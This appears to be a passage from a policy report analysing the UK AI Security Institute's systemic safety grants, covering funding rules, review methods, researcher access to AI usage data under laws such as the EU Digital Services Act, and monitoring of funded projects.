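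Some public funders pay the whole cost. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA2 Phase 1 proposal guidelines* (2025) set funding at 100% of project costs, and the Alignment Project covers 100% of eligible costs. The 80% rule gets the government more research for each pound, since a £200,000 award supports £250,000 of work, but only if the university has a spare £50,000. A university that won five such grants would need £250,000, so the rule favours rich institutions over those that AISI said it had overlooked.

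The 12-month limit also favours established groups that already employ suitable researchers. AISI ruled out extensions except in exceptional circumstances covered by equality law, and made teams pay for any overrun. It planned to choose the winners by mid-January 2025 and start the grants on 5 February, about three weeks later. Few universities can advertise and fill a post that quickly. If a new researcher arrived in early May, only nine months would remain, and the team would need 2.3 full-time researchers to use the 21 months of researcher time it had budgeted for.

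Applicants to the Alignment Project made the same complaint. One told the AI Security Institute that having to start within two weeks of the decision left no time to recruit anyone. A funder could solve this by starting the 12 months when the first researcher begins work, but no later than perhaps four months after the award. The delay would be awkward for a budget that expires in March, but it would cost no extra money.

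### The timetable

AISI and UKRI planned for 16 weeks between the opening of the call and the start of the grants. The dates come from AISI's notice to applicants and UKRI's appeal for reviewers.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| **15 October 2024** | The call opens, and UKRI begins recruiting reviewers |
| **25 November** | UKRI stops recruiting reviewers |
| **26 November** | Applications close, one minute before midnight |
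| **28 November to 5 December** | Reviewers score the applications in the sift |
| **Mid-December** | Applicants learn whether they are on the shortlist |
| **Early January 2025** | An expert panel assesses the shortlist |
| **9 January** | Deadline for shortlisted teams to send detailed budgets and information on partners |
| **Mid-January** | AISI makes its final decision |
| **5 February** | The grants begin |

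Applicants had six weeks, which is short for a project that needs a hospital's agreement but workable for a team that already has contacts at one. AISI asked for only a rough budget at first, so the other 200 or so teams never had to prepare a detailed one.

The reviewers had much less time. They had one week to read and score proposals, from a Thursday morning to noon the following Thursday, although the shortlist was not due until mid-December. UKRI had stopped recruiting reviewers the day before applications closed, when most applicants had probably not yet submitted. If 50 proposals on hospitals had arrived on the final evening, UKRI would have had to assign them to whoever had already volunteered. A reserve list of reviewers by subject would have helped, as would a short notice of intent from applicants two weeks before the deadline.

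If the panel waited for the detailed budgets in January, it had about a week before the final decision was due. Discussing each of the 82 shortlisted applications for 20 minutes would take 27 hours, or almost four working days. The panel may have started earlier without the budgets, or spent most of its time on applications its members disagreed about.

AISI announced the winners after it changed its name on 14 February, at least nine days after the planned start. The winning teams may have known before then. Any team that didn't would have lost part of its 12-month grant period, or at least some of the time to prepare for it.

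### From 300 applications to 20

The AI Security Institute (AISI) received more than 300 applications for its systemic safety grants, according to *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*. More than 150 outside reviewers eliminated most of them, leaving a shortlist of 82, about 27%. A panel chaired by Siân John, chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group, then assessed the shortlist on merit and potential impact. AISI funded 20 projects, which is 24% of the shortlist and under 7% of all applications.

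The sift accounted for almost four-fifths of the rejections and was the stage with the least time for each application. UKRI asked its reviewers for about 450 hours in total, or half an hour per reading if three people read each application.

A reviewer can tell in half an hour whether a proposal is out of scope or badly thought out, but needs longer to decide which of two decent proposals about hospitals is better, especially if the reviewer works on telecoms.

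The applicants' own time was probably a much larger burden. If each application took five working days, 300 applications took 1,500 days, or nearly seven years of one person's work. On the budget above, 20 full-size grants pay for 35 years of research. Applicants would then have spent one year applying for every five years of research that AISI funded, and more than 90% of that time would have gone into failed applications. AISI encouraged unsuccessful applicants to try the Alignment Project, but a proposal to study hospital outages would have needed heavy rewriting to fit a fund for alignment.

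Limits on the number of applications reduce this waste. AISI let each person lead one application and co-lead one other. Its rules for universities were less clear, because its notice allowed only one bid "as the lead organisation" but its answers to applicants set no limit for a host organisation. The results suggest that the more generous rule applied, since Oxford is listed first on three winning projects, and Edinburgh and King's College London on two each. A limit of one per university would have excluded four of those seven projects. It would also have moved the first round of selection into the universities, where a dean might well prefer a famous professor to a group unknown to AISI.

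### Partial randomisation

When reviewers cannot reliably rank the middling applications, a funder can choose among them by lot, a method called partial randomisation. The reviewers still accept the best applications and reject the worst.

Suppose 300 teams apply for 82 places on a shortlist. The reviewers agree that 50 applications are strong and 180 are weak. The other 70 enter a draw for the remaining 32 places, so each has a 46% chance.

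The argument for a draw depends on how noisy the scores are. If hundreds of people scored two similar applications from one to six, one might average 4.2 and the other 3.9, with a typical individual score falling about one point above or below the average. If only three people score each application and their errors follow a bell curve, the worse application comes out ahead about 36% of the time. With eight reviewers each, that falls to 27%. Getting it down to 10% would take 37 reviewers per application. At half an hour per review, 300 applications would then need 5,550 hours of reading, about 12 times what UKRI asked for.

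A draw would pick the worse application half the time instead of 36% of the time, but it saves the time reviewers would spend arguing over tiny differences. It also removes a likely source of bias, because a reviewer who can't separate two proposals on their merits may fall back on the applicants' reputations, which matters for a programme that hopes to find groups it has underestimated.

AISI reserved the right to use partial randomisation in the sift, but there is no good evidence that it did. In its announcement, AISI credits the shortlist of 82 to the reviewers and does not mention a lottery. The number also weakly suggests that there was no lottery, because a funder that draws lots has to decide how many places to fill and would be more likely to choose a round number such as 80, whereas a cut-off score could easily produce 82. Neither point is conclusive. AISI could easily clarify whether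 it used a lottery, and it owes this to the applicants who missed the shortlist, who may want to know whether to rewrite their proposals or resubmit them unchanged.

If the funder holds the lottery at the sift, a weak application that gets through by luck does little harm, because it still has to convince the panel, but a good application that loses the draw has no second chance. The funder should therefore use the draw only for applications that reviewers can't separate, and send any that one reviewer loved and another hated to a further reader.

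A draw can also leave a whole sector, such as schools, off the shortlist. A separate draw for each sector would prevent that. If ten of the 70 middling applications concerned schools, the funder could reserve four or five of the 32 places for them.

A lottery for places on the shortlist would involve too few teams to measure what a grant achieves. Some researchers hope lotteries can do this, since only chance separates the winners from the losers. But if 32 teams won places and 38 did not, and the panel funded the winners at the overall rate of 24%, only about eight teams would receive grants. Comparing the two groups would mostly compare teams that received nothing. To learn much from a lottery, a funder would have to use it for the awards themselves, over several rounds.

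### Distributed peer review

Funders can also deal with noisy scores by collecting more of them. In distributed peer review, each applicant must review other applications, so the supply of reviewers grows with the number of applicants. UKRI is trying this in a competition on explainable AI, which aims to let people understand how AI systems reach their results. The competition is for early- and mid-career researchers, and its rules are in UKRI's *Next-generation AI*.

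Each team receives about eight applications and has three weeks to score them from one to six and write comments. A team can name two reviewers, who then take four applications each. If either misses the deadline without a good excuse, UKRI rejects the team's own application. UKRI ranks the applications by their average scores and sorts them into three tiers: those it will fund first, those it will consider and those it will reject. It may then adjust the selection to get a spread of subjects, regions and institutions.

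Applicants who review each other's applications might mark down their rivals. UKRI mainly guards against this by dividing the applications into two pools and ranking each pool separately. Teams in each pool review only applications from the other, so a team that gives every application a score of one hurts teams in the other pool but doesn't improve its own rank. UKRI also prevents any two teams from reviewing each other, so they can't trade high scores. Moderators look for reviewers who give low scores without explaining them, and UKRI may reject those reviewers' own applications.

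Splitting the applications into two pools carries a small risk, because one pool may be stronger than the other. If 40 of 300 applications deserve funding and UKRI divides all 300 at random, each pool will usually contain between 14 and 26 of the good ones. That is enough to fill ten awards in each pool, although awards will be harder to win in the stronger one.

If the systemic grants had used the method, it would have produced 2,400 reviews. At half an hour each, they would have taken 1,200 hours in total, nearly three times what UKRI's volunteers were due to spend, but only four hours per applicant team. Every unsuccessful team would also have received eight sets of comments, whereas the Alignment Project gives individual feedback only to unsuccessful applicants who reach the shortlist.

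The UK government already uses a lighter version to allocate time on its AI supercomputers. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026, each applicant reviews up to five other applications within three to four weeks. The guidance recommends at least 250 words of comments per review, and the government rejects the applications of people who miss the deadline.

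There is little evidence that distributed review chooses better projects. UKRI reports "positive results so far" from the European Southern Observatory, which runs telescopes in Chile, and from a scheme of the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder. UKRI gives no figures, and may mean only that the process was quicker or that applicants liked the feedback. Its Metascience Unit, which studies how to fund research, will evaluate the pilot and ask applicants for their views. The unit would learn more by also having two conventional panels separately score the same sample of applications. Conventional panels disagree with each other too, so distributed review should not have to match a panel's scores more closely than a second panel would.

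Having applicants review each other's proposals has two drawbacks for research on AI in use. The applicants decide what counts as good work, so if most of them are computer scientists, mostly computer scientists will judge a study based on watching nurses. Under the conventional method, UKRI can correct for this by inviting more reviewers who do fieldwork. Proposals would also circulate among eight competing teams, which is uncomfortable for a company with a new product and unacceptable for a team that has found a weakness in a hospital's systems. UKRI forbids reviewers to share what they read or to feed it into generative AI, but a funder would do better to send such proposals to a few reviewers it has already vetted.

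These problems are manageable in a first round of screening. A funder could have applicants score each other's proposals, put the strongest group through, choose among the middle group by lottery, and let a panel that includes people from hospitals and other workplaces decide the final mix of projects.

### The research sponsor

The Challenge Fund tries to improve the proposals it receives. Applicants first send in an expression of interest with a short budget summary. AISI then assigns each shortlisted team a research sponsor, a staff member who helps the team write the full application.

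AISI at first allowed up to 12 weeks for each of its two decisions, or 24 weeks in all. It later cut this to a maximum of eight. Teams could apply at any time until 1 August 2025. A fund that takes applications as they arrive can spread the work over the year, but it has to judge each proposal without knowing which proposals will come later.

A short first stage saves applicants a lot of work. If 300 teams each spend one day on an expression of interest and 40 of them then spend five days on a full application, the total is 500 days, compared with 1,500 if all 300 write full applications. Applicants also get help from sponsors, who in the Alignment Project, which uses the same model, advise on a proposal's scope, methods, risks and budget. A sponsor might know that a hospital supplier is about to withdraw the tool a team wants to study, or that another team is already studying it, and could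 suggest changes, while an outside reviewer could only mark the proposal down.

Help with applications matters most to people who have never applied for a government grant. The AI Security Institute has said that budgeting often confused Challenge Fund applicants. A charity that knows care homes well but doesn't understand overheads has a much better chance of funding if someone explains overheads before the panel sees its budget.

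The drawback of using sponsors is a loss of independence. In the Alignment Project, sponsors judge the expressions of interest, help the successful teams with their proposals, and may later hold meetings to review their progress. AISI sensibly keeps sponsors off the final panel, and the Challenge Fund should do the same if it doesn't already. But this rule doesn't help a team whose idea the sponsor rejected at the first stage, because the panel never sees that proposal.

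Sponsors can also change what a project is about. AISI's staff know a great deal about testing models, and a team that needs their approval will tend to listen to them. For example, a team might propose to study why nurses ignore a chatbot's warnings, and the sponsor might reasonably suggest adding a test of how often the warnings are right. If the test takes up four of the project's nine months and the team drops its second hospital, the fund ends up paying for another model evaluation, even though the sponsor saw each change as an improvement.

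Criticism of government is even more awkward, because a team that wants to study whether a government department adopted an AI tool too quickly would have to develop the idea with an employee of another department. Most sponsors would probably behave well, but the team might soften its question without being asked.

Whether better fit is worth this loss depends on how much the funder already knows. The systemic grants were a first, broad round, in which AISI wanted outsiders to point out problems it had missed. Its own staff were poorly placed to recognise those problems, so independent review was the better choice. Sponsors suit a later, narrower call, when the funder knows what it needs and the main danger is that a good team will answer a slightly different question.

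For research in hospitals, the sponsor could also come from outside AISI. A clinical safety officer would know more about what is feasible on a ward and would have less interest in models. Whoever the sponsor is, the panel should read the original expression of interest alongside the final proposal. If a study of nurses has become a test of a chatbot, the panel can then ask who suggested the change.

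## Getting access to deployed systems, usage data and incident reports

A grant pays for researchers' time, but most of the evidence about AI in use belongs to somebody else. If a patient doubles her dose because of a chatbot's answer and ends up in hospital, the developer has the record of what she asked, the hospital has a record of her condition on arrival, and perhaps only she knows that she doubled the dose and why. A team with £200,000 has only 12 months to persuade all three to share what they know, and it can't use the money to overcome a refusal.

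### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can show | Typical bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Usage records** | Developers, and users who export their own | What people ask and how conversations develop | Donors tend to be heavy users, and records omit what people did next |
| **Incident reports** | Organisations that use AI, regulators, public databases | How a particular failure happened | Nobody reports a harm that nobody noticed or linked to AI |
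| **Field studies in workplaces** | The research team, if an employer lets it in | How AI changes people's work | Confident employers agree more readily |
| **Tests of live products** | Anyone with an account | How the product answers a chosen question today | The testers' questions differ from real users' |
| **Traces of agents' actions** | Developers, and the organisations whose systems the agents use | The order of events | Each holder sees only part of the sequence |

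The largest sets of usage records belong to companies. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) draws on 686,722 conversations that 54,841 people had with Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. The study included at most 250 users from each country, which suits comparisons between countries but leaves very few people in each. If one in ten of the British users asked about the law, a study of legal advice in Britain using these records would have at most 25 people.

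Records bought from a data company can have other faults. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 317 conversations supplied by Aiso, which helps brands become more visible in AI answers. Aiso had selected the conversations for their relevance to business research. Some may end before the user gets an answer, and the topic matching included fictional scenarios. Researchers studying medical advice with such a collection could mistake a poisoning in a novelist's plot for a real patient's case.

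An incident report can explain one failure well, but the number of reports is a poor measure of safety. If one hospital files 40 reports for 100,000 uses of its AI tool and another files 10 for 10,000, the second has fewer reports but two and a half times the rate. Even that higher rate may only reflect more diligent reporting. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes the general point that a measure can be very good for detecting failures and still be unsuitable for ranking two systems.

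Some harms have no single incident to report. Someone might ask a chatbot about chest pain every night for three months and gradually stop seeing a doctor, even though each answer was reasonable. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that users should be able to report a sequence without identifying one offending sentence. It also recommends long-term studies of products that offer recurring personal advice. Because such studies are expensive and could delay useful products, it would require less evidence for a tool with an isolated task. A funder that only makes 12-month grants will miss many of these slow harms.

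Field studies show how AI use affects people beyond their interactions with the tool. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a field study of generative AI at work, in which workers juggled several AI tasks at once, took on wider jobs, and found their work more intense and fragmented. Managers who looked only at capability scores might have expected a simple gain in productivity. The developer's records would probably have shown only that the workers used the tool a lot.

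Tests of live products are much cheaper. A team can ask a chatbot the same question about a drug dose 100 times and count the wrong answers. But a new test account lacks the history that the chatbot may draw on when it answers a regular user, and the developer may change the product the following week.

AI agents could record much of the evidence automatically. *Governing AI Agents* points out that developers can design AI agents, unlike human agents, to log their own actions in detail. But the records are hard to join when different organizations hold them. When an agent wrongly cancels an appointment, for example, the developer's log may show the instruction while the hospital's log shows the cancellation. Agent identifiers would make the logs easier to match if they also showed which developer is accountable, as *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring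 of AI* recommends.

### Voluntary releases and donated conversations

A developer that releases data voluntarily chooses the subject and period they cover, and can stop at any time. For the Copilot study, Microsoft removed personal information with its own filters, and its own ethics and privacy teams reviewed the procedures. These were sensible precautions, but an outside team could not have insisted on seeing, for example, the conversations of people who later came to harm. The paper appeared in May 2026, 20 months after the last conversation.

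Users can also export their chat histories and donate them to researchers. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people donated 138,000 conversations. They received $5 for the conversations and up to about $7 more for a survey and other files. Each donor needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excludes, for example, someone who used ChatGPT only once, to ask about a lump, and believed the answer. Researchers can also recruit donors through a data company, as *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) did to study ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about subjects including health and finance.

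Donation lets researchers get usage data without going through the developer, but it creates a serious privacy problem. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of donors in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, removes names and contact details on the donor's own device before upload. Its public dataset contains labels such as topic and month, and academics must sign an agreement to see a subset of the text. Removing names may not be enough. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) examines this problem in the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people from the same four countries. Several years of questions about the same rare illness, employer and street could easily identify someone. Donors also can't consent on behalf of the people they mention, such as a mother with dementia.

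### Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, describes two routes. Under Article 40(12), researchers ask the company for data already publicly accessible on its service. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can obtain internal data to study systemic risks in the EU. The DSA uses "systemic risk" in yet another sense, which includes illegal content and harm to elections, minors and public health.

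On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, and the extra duties apply by January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that its 159.1 million search users in the EU are only part of its user base. They think the ordinary chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. Researchers may therefore be unable to get data on a conversation in which someone describes a rash and ChatGPT answers without searching the web. Article 40(12) probably adds little, because most conversations with a chatbot are private.

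No researcher was known to have obtained internal data by September 2026. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). None had succeeded by 16 September, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS. On 4 September, Vermeulen and Lemoine had written that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to investigate Google's AI Overviews. But AlgorithmWatch itself describes only a request, so they were probably describing an application as if it had succeeded.

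Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don't succeed*, describe their team's failed application for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and the deciding authority refused on 19 February 2026 because the application failed five of seven conditions. They had not proved that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the authority. Their security plans followed the standards of their successful grant applications, but the authority required more. They now advise researchers to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start.

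Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), the regulator in the company's home country, which for ChatGPT is Ireland's, has 80 working days to decide on a request for data, or longer if it gives reasons. The company then has 15 days to ask for changes, and the regulator has 15 days to respond. If the company still objects, it has five working days to request mediation, which must start within 20 working days and last no more than 40. A request that goes through every stage could take about 33 weeks, leaving little more than four months of a 12-month grant.

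However, a team can apply for data before its funding is confirmed. The application must name the project's funders and the amounts, but it may list funding that is still under evaluation. A funder could therefore encourage shortlisted teams to apply before it chooses the winners.

British universities can use this route because, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, researchers can be based anywhere. The research must concern risks in the EU, though, so a study of British patients would not qualify. A diagnostic tool that only hospitals buy would not be covered either, because it would never have the required 45 million users.

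Researchers also have to work out what data to request. Companies must publish catalogues of their internal data, but Weller called these catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. The companies also produce the data themselves, which is awkward when researchers are studying the risks of their services. Victor Alamercery, a Commission official quoted in Alliancy's *DSA, EHDS*, recommends checking the data against transparency reports, advertising registers and court documents. The companies' annual risk assessments and audits are also public. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that this year's cover generative AI much more thoroughly, with Google adding risks related to suicide, self-harm and unhealthy relationships with chatbots. They warn that the documents do not establish whether users are safe.

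### Incident duties and public databases

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents, such as a death or a major disruption of infrastructure, to a national authority. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. Neither duty gives researchers a right to read the reports. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, so a project starting now can't count on them. Even then, the duty for high-risk systems will not cover near misses or failures outside the EU, such as one in a Leeds hospital.

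Anyone can use the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news coverage. It is useful for learning what kinds of failure occur but much less useful for estimating how often, because news outlets are more likely to report a chatbot that invents a court case than one that wastes a nurse's afternoon.

### Hospitals and regulators

A hospital can give researchers access to its wards, its own incident reports and an AI tool's local logs, none of which a developer can offer. Research with its patients or staff normally needs the hospital's agreement and the health service's approval, and often an ethics committee's too. The hospital's agreement covers only that hospital. A regulator may have incident reports from the whole country, but it collected them for enforcement and may not be free to share them.

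The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation, will give EU researchers broader access to medical records, opening the first categories of health data to approved research from 2029 and more from 2031. Researchers can use the data to train, test and validate AI models, and one procedure will cover several countries. Data holders may charge for preparing the data, and Marie Zins of France's data protection authority warned at the event Alliancy covered that the best-funded teams might benefit most. Medical records also leave a gap for research on AI in use, because they rarely record whether a chatbot influenced a patient's decision, such as to stop taking her tablets.

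### Protection for people who test products

Researchers can test a live product without data from the company, but the company can still stop them. If its terms of service forbid automated queries or attempts to get round safeguards, it can close the researchers' accounts or threaten to sue. In Britain, testing that involves accessing a system without authorisation can be a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

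The clearest recent gain for researchers concerns a social network, X. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because it had made it too hard for researchers to obtain public data. *X's Data Access Remedies* (Samuel, 2026) reports that X's terms must now state that eligible researchers are not contractually barred from scraping this data (collecting it automatically from the site). It is uncertain whether this works in practice, since X had given direct access to none of the applicants in the tracker Samuel cites. The remedy also does not help researchers test whether a chatbot will recommend a lethal dose.

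A funder can get its grantees some of this protection by having developers agree not to suspend or sue teams that follow set rules, such as reporting flaws privately first and leaving other people's data alone. The agreement would bind only the companies that sign it, and it couldn't protect a tester from prosecution.

### Public computing

Time on the British government's AI supercomputers can make donated usage records safer to study, though it doesn't give researchers any records or access to closed models. *How People Use ChatGPT* classified conversations by sending them to an AI vendor's interface, under the vendor's terms. A team with its own computing power can classify them with an open model instead, without sending people's medical questions to an AI company.

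The selection criteria do not favour such teams. Under the *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, reviewers consider whether an applicant has used GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and whether the research depends on having more of them. A group that has spent ten years working on hospital wards would score badly on both. A funder could reserve some computing time for its grantees and pay an engineer to help them use it.

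### A worked example: legal and medical advice

In its sample problem for applicants, AISI asks how to classify and monitor people's reliance on AI, and which tools would support adequate reliance on the legal and medical information AI provides. AISI noted that public bodies had neither figures on how much people use AI for such advice nor standard measures of appropriate reliance.

A 12-month project would ideally have the following data. The waiting times are rough planning estimates.

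| Data | Holder | Permission | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of legal and medical conversations in Britain | Developers | A contract with each | Three months, or for ever |
| Individual conversations, and what people did next | Users | Their consent and university ethics approval | One to two months |
| Whether the answers were right | Nobody yet | Contracts with doctors and lawyers | Two weeks |
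| Patients and clients who arrive with a chatbot's advice | Surgeries and law centres | Each organisation's agreement, and health service approval for surgeries | Three to six months |
| Reports of harm | Public databases and regulators | None for the databases, an agreement for the rest | Up to six months |

A developer that cooperates would not have to share any conversations. The team could send it a program that recognises legal and medical questions, and the developer would run the program on a random sample and return monthly totals. To check the totals, the team would include 200 donated conversations in the run and compare the program's labels with those it had already assigned by hand.

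If the developer refuses, the team can still recruit 500 people who have recently asked a chatbot for legal or medical advice. Each donates one conversation and answers questions about what happened next. Doctors and lawyers then judge the advice without knowing whether the donor followed it. This gives two measures:

- **Over-reliance:** the share of wrong answers that people followed.
- **Under-reliance:** the share of right answers that people ignored.

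If 75 of the 500 answers are wrong and people followed 30 of those, over-reliance is 40%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If people ignored 85 of the 425 right answers, under-reliance is 20%, with a margin of four points. The study could show that over-reliance is common, but it could not reliably compare law with medicine because each field would have only about 37 wrong answers and a margin of around 16 points.

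The study's non-staff costs would be about £22,200, just within the £25,000 that a full-size systemic grant could plausibly set aside for them. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, 45% of participants said they used AI for medical advice. At that rate, the team would have to screen about 1,100 people to find 500 donors, which would cost £2,200 at £2 each. Paying the donors £20 each would cost £10,000. Two experts spending ten minutes each on every conversation would need 167 hours, or about £10,000 at £60 an hour.

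Asking donors for one conversation instead of their whole history protects privacy, but it lets them withhold embarrassing ones. People who followed terrible advice may be the least willing to take part, and those seriously harmed may be unable to. The study could therefore underestimate the rate of over-reliance. The fallback also cannot be used to estimate how many people in Britain ask for such advice, which would require the developers' totals or a large survey.

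The team should treat the fallback as its main plan from the first day and the developer's totals as a bonus. Ethics approval would take the first two months, and collecting and judging conversations the next six. If a developer signs in month five, its figures can still go into the final analysis. If the team instead relied on the developer and was refused in month five, it would have only seven months left and would not yet have recruited anyone to donate conversations.

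### What a funder can do before the call opens

A funder can negotiate access once for all its teams. If 20 teams each need data from three organisations, separate talks mean 60 negotiations, many of them with the same few developers. AISI already has contacts at the developers because it tests their models. The danger is that the terms of access will determine what gets studied. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* describes a common mistake in which evaluators start from the data they have instead of the decision they need to inform. If a developer offers only topic counts, teams funded to use that data will count topics and won't find out whether patients took the wrong dose. The funder should agree the research questions before negotiating access and reserve part of the budget for teams that don't depend on the agreement.

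The cheapest option is to require a letter from the data holder. A useful letter would name the dataset, the date of access and the person responsible, and confirm that the team may publish. A general statement of support is worth very little. Letters are easiest to get for a professor who has worked with the data holder for years, and hardest for the groups that AISI hoped to discover. The funder can reduce this problem by asking only shortlisted teams for letters and by accepting a credible fallback design in place of a letter.

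The third option is to pay for shared infrastructure, such as a standing panel of donors or a secure computer system that holds several hospitals' records. France has a model for the secure system. Its committee on statistical confidentiality handles almost 750 requests a year and gives access to 579 administrative sources, so researchers do not have to approach each data producer separately.

Spending on infrastructure leaves less money for grants, but it could soon increase the total amount of research. Suppose 20 teams would each lose three months of a 12-month grant to negotiating access. They would do 180 months of research in total. If the funder instead spent £800,000, the value of four grants, on infrastructure that removed the delay, the other 16 teams would do 192 months. The gain would be larger in a second round, when the funder would pay only running costs. If the infrastructure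 saved each team only one month, the total would fall to 160 months, and the funder would need later rounds to recover the loss.

For a first, exploratory funding call, the best choice is probably a donor panel with a standard agreement for hospitals, since neither depends on a developer's goodwill. A larger second call could justify the secure system. Negotiating with developers is worth trying in both, provided this doesn't delay either call.

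### Secrecy and friendly findings

Companies have some good reasons to refuse access. Usage records can reveal a product's weak points to competitors and attackers, and a leak of patients' conversations would seriously harm the patients. The EU has sensible rules for vetted researchers, under which a company's commercial concerns do not automatically justify refusing access but can change how it is given. For example, researchers may have to work on a secure system from which they cannot copy the data. A funder could put the same principle in its own agreements.

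Findings from secure systems are harder to check because outside reviewers cannot see the data. Goanta and Iamnitchi expect very sensitive research to need new forms of peer review. One solution is to let a second team into the system for a week to rerun the first team's analysis.

The most damaging bias arises when access depends on what researchers are likely to find. Suppose a team asks ten hospitals for access to measure what share of an AI tool's errors their staff catch. Staff catch 70% in the four hospitals that agree and 40% in the six that refuse. The average across all ten is 52%, but the team can report only the 70% it measured. This bias can arise even if nobody falsifies data and no hospital behaves badly.

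Excluding operators altogether would not help, since they control the most informative data. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* recommends contracts that disclose how the evaluators collected, defined and analysed the data, along with outside audits and independent replication. A funder could add these terms:

- The data holder has 30 days to check a draft for personal data and trade secrets, and cannot object to the conclusions.
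- Access lasts until the end of the grant, whatever the interim results.
- The team publishes how many organisations it approached and how many refused.

On the second term, a legal right to access is much better than voluntary access. Under the DSA, the regulator can withdraw access from a researcher who no longer meets the conditions, according to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*. A company that shares data voluntarily can end access because it dislikes the first results, unless it has signed a contract that prevents this. Some hospitals and developers will refuse to sign. The funder should record who refused and over which term, because a regulator that later considers making access compulsory will need that list.

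## Monitoring the projects and judging the programme

AISI had to keep track of 20 projects with little in common beyond a 12-month limit. One team was studying how judges might use AI agents, and another was studying what AI in wearable devices reveals about people. Even if every team finished on time and published a paper, AISI would not know whether hospitals or courts were any safer, or whether the teams would have done the same research without its money.

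### Following the work

Under the rules for the systemic grants, monitoring relied more on conversation than on paperwork. Programme officers were to use their regular contact with the teams to increase the work's impact and give the AI Safety Institute (AISI) an overview of the programme. According to AISI, teams also had to attend regular meetings and present unfinished work, and each project's British leader had to report on progress.

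The Challenge Fund is more formal. The AI Security Institute holds a kick-off meeting within two weeks of signing the agreement, and teams then report against financial and non-financial measures. Its monthly payments depend on these reports, so the funder quickly learns of a missed milestone. But a report may show only that a hospital has not signed. A programme officer who phones can find out that the hospital's lawyers object to one clause, and perhaps that another team has already solved the problem.

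At half a day a month per project, one officer can give 20 projects this kind of attention in ten working days a month, about half of their time. Each team would spend a day a month on reporting and another on meetings, or 24 days a year. A full-size grant probably pays for 21 researcher-months, or 420 working days, so the 24 days would take up almost 6% of the research time. That seems reasonable as long as the meetings help and someone reads the reports.

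At meetings between teams, those that hope for a larger grant will want to impress the people who award it. To counter this, a funder could ask every team to present one thing that went wrong. The other teams would learn more from hearing about a hospital's refusal, for example, than from another report of progress, and admitting to problems would become normal.

### The two success criteria

The two main criteria for the first phase's success were whether it identified promising directions for larger grants and built a shared understanding of systemic AI safety among the teams and beyond.

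These are sensible aims for £4 million of exploratory research, but both are easy to report as met, because almost every team will consider its own subject promising.

The first criterion is harder to meet if the funder decides in advance which results would persuade it to stop. Before a study of an AI tool that reads scans, AISI could decide that it will pay for a larger trial if staff catch fewer than 60% of the tool's errors, but not if they catch more than 90%. A result of 95% would then count as a success too, because a £200,000 grant would have saved AISI from spending £1 million on a minor problem.

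AISI could also measure shared understanding by asking the 20 project leaders, at the start and end of the year, whether each of ten sample proposals belongs in the field. Two leaders picked at random would agree about 49% of the time on a proposal that split the group 12 to 8, and about 81% of the time on one that split it 18 to 2. Asking hospital managers and rejected applicants the same questions would show whether the understanding had spread beyond the funded teams.

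Neither of the two main criteria requires anyone to use the research, although AISI's initial goals included outputs that governments and others could adopt quickly. The programme could therefore succeed on both criteria without any hospital changing what it does. That may be acceptable for a first phase, provided a second phase follows.

### What the projects produced

The Alan Turing Institute's project on disinformation is the easiest to trace. Stockwell (2025), in *Meta Oversight Board Submission Nov 2025*, says it is part of the systemic grants programme and promises a report in early 2026. The report, "Adding Fuel to the Fire", was out by 11 February, about a year after the grants were due to begin.

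*UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026) describes a team that reviewed existing research, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and simulated a security incident involving AI. The team identified at least 15 major crises since July 2024 in which AI-related information threats played a part.

*Riot Starter* (Stockwell, 2026) gives examples of AI helping to create, spread and repeat false content. After the Bondi Beach attack in December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a deepfake that appeared to show a survivor faking his injuries, and it received more than 10 million views. After the murder of three girls in Southport in 2024, an AI-driven news site called Channel3Now was the first to publish false information about the suspect. During the 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, Grok, the chatbot built into the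 social network X, misidentified old footage of a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

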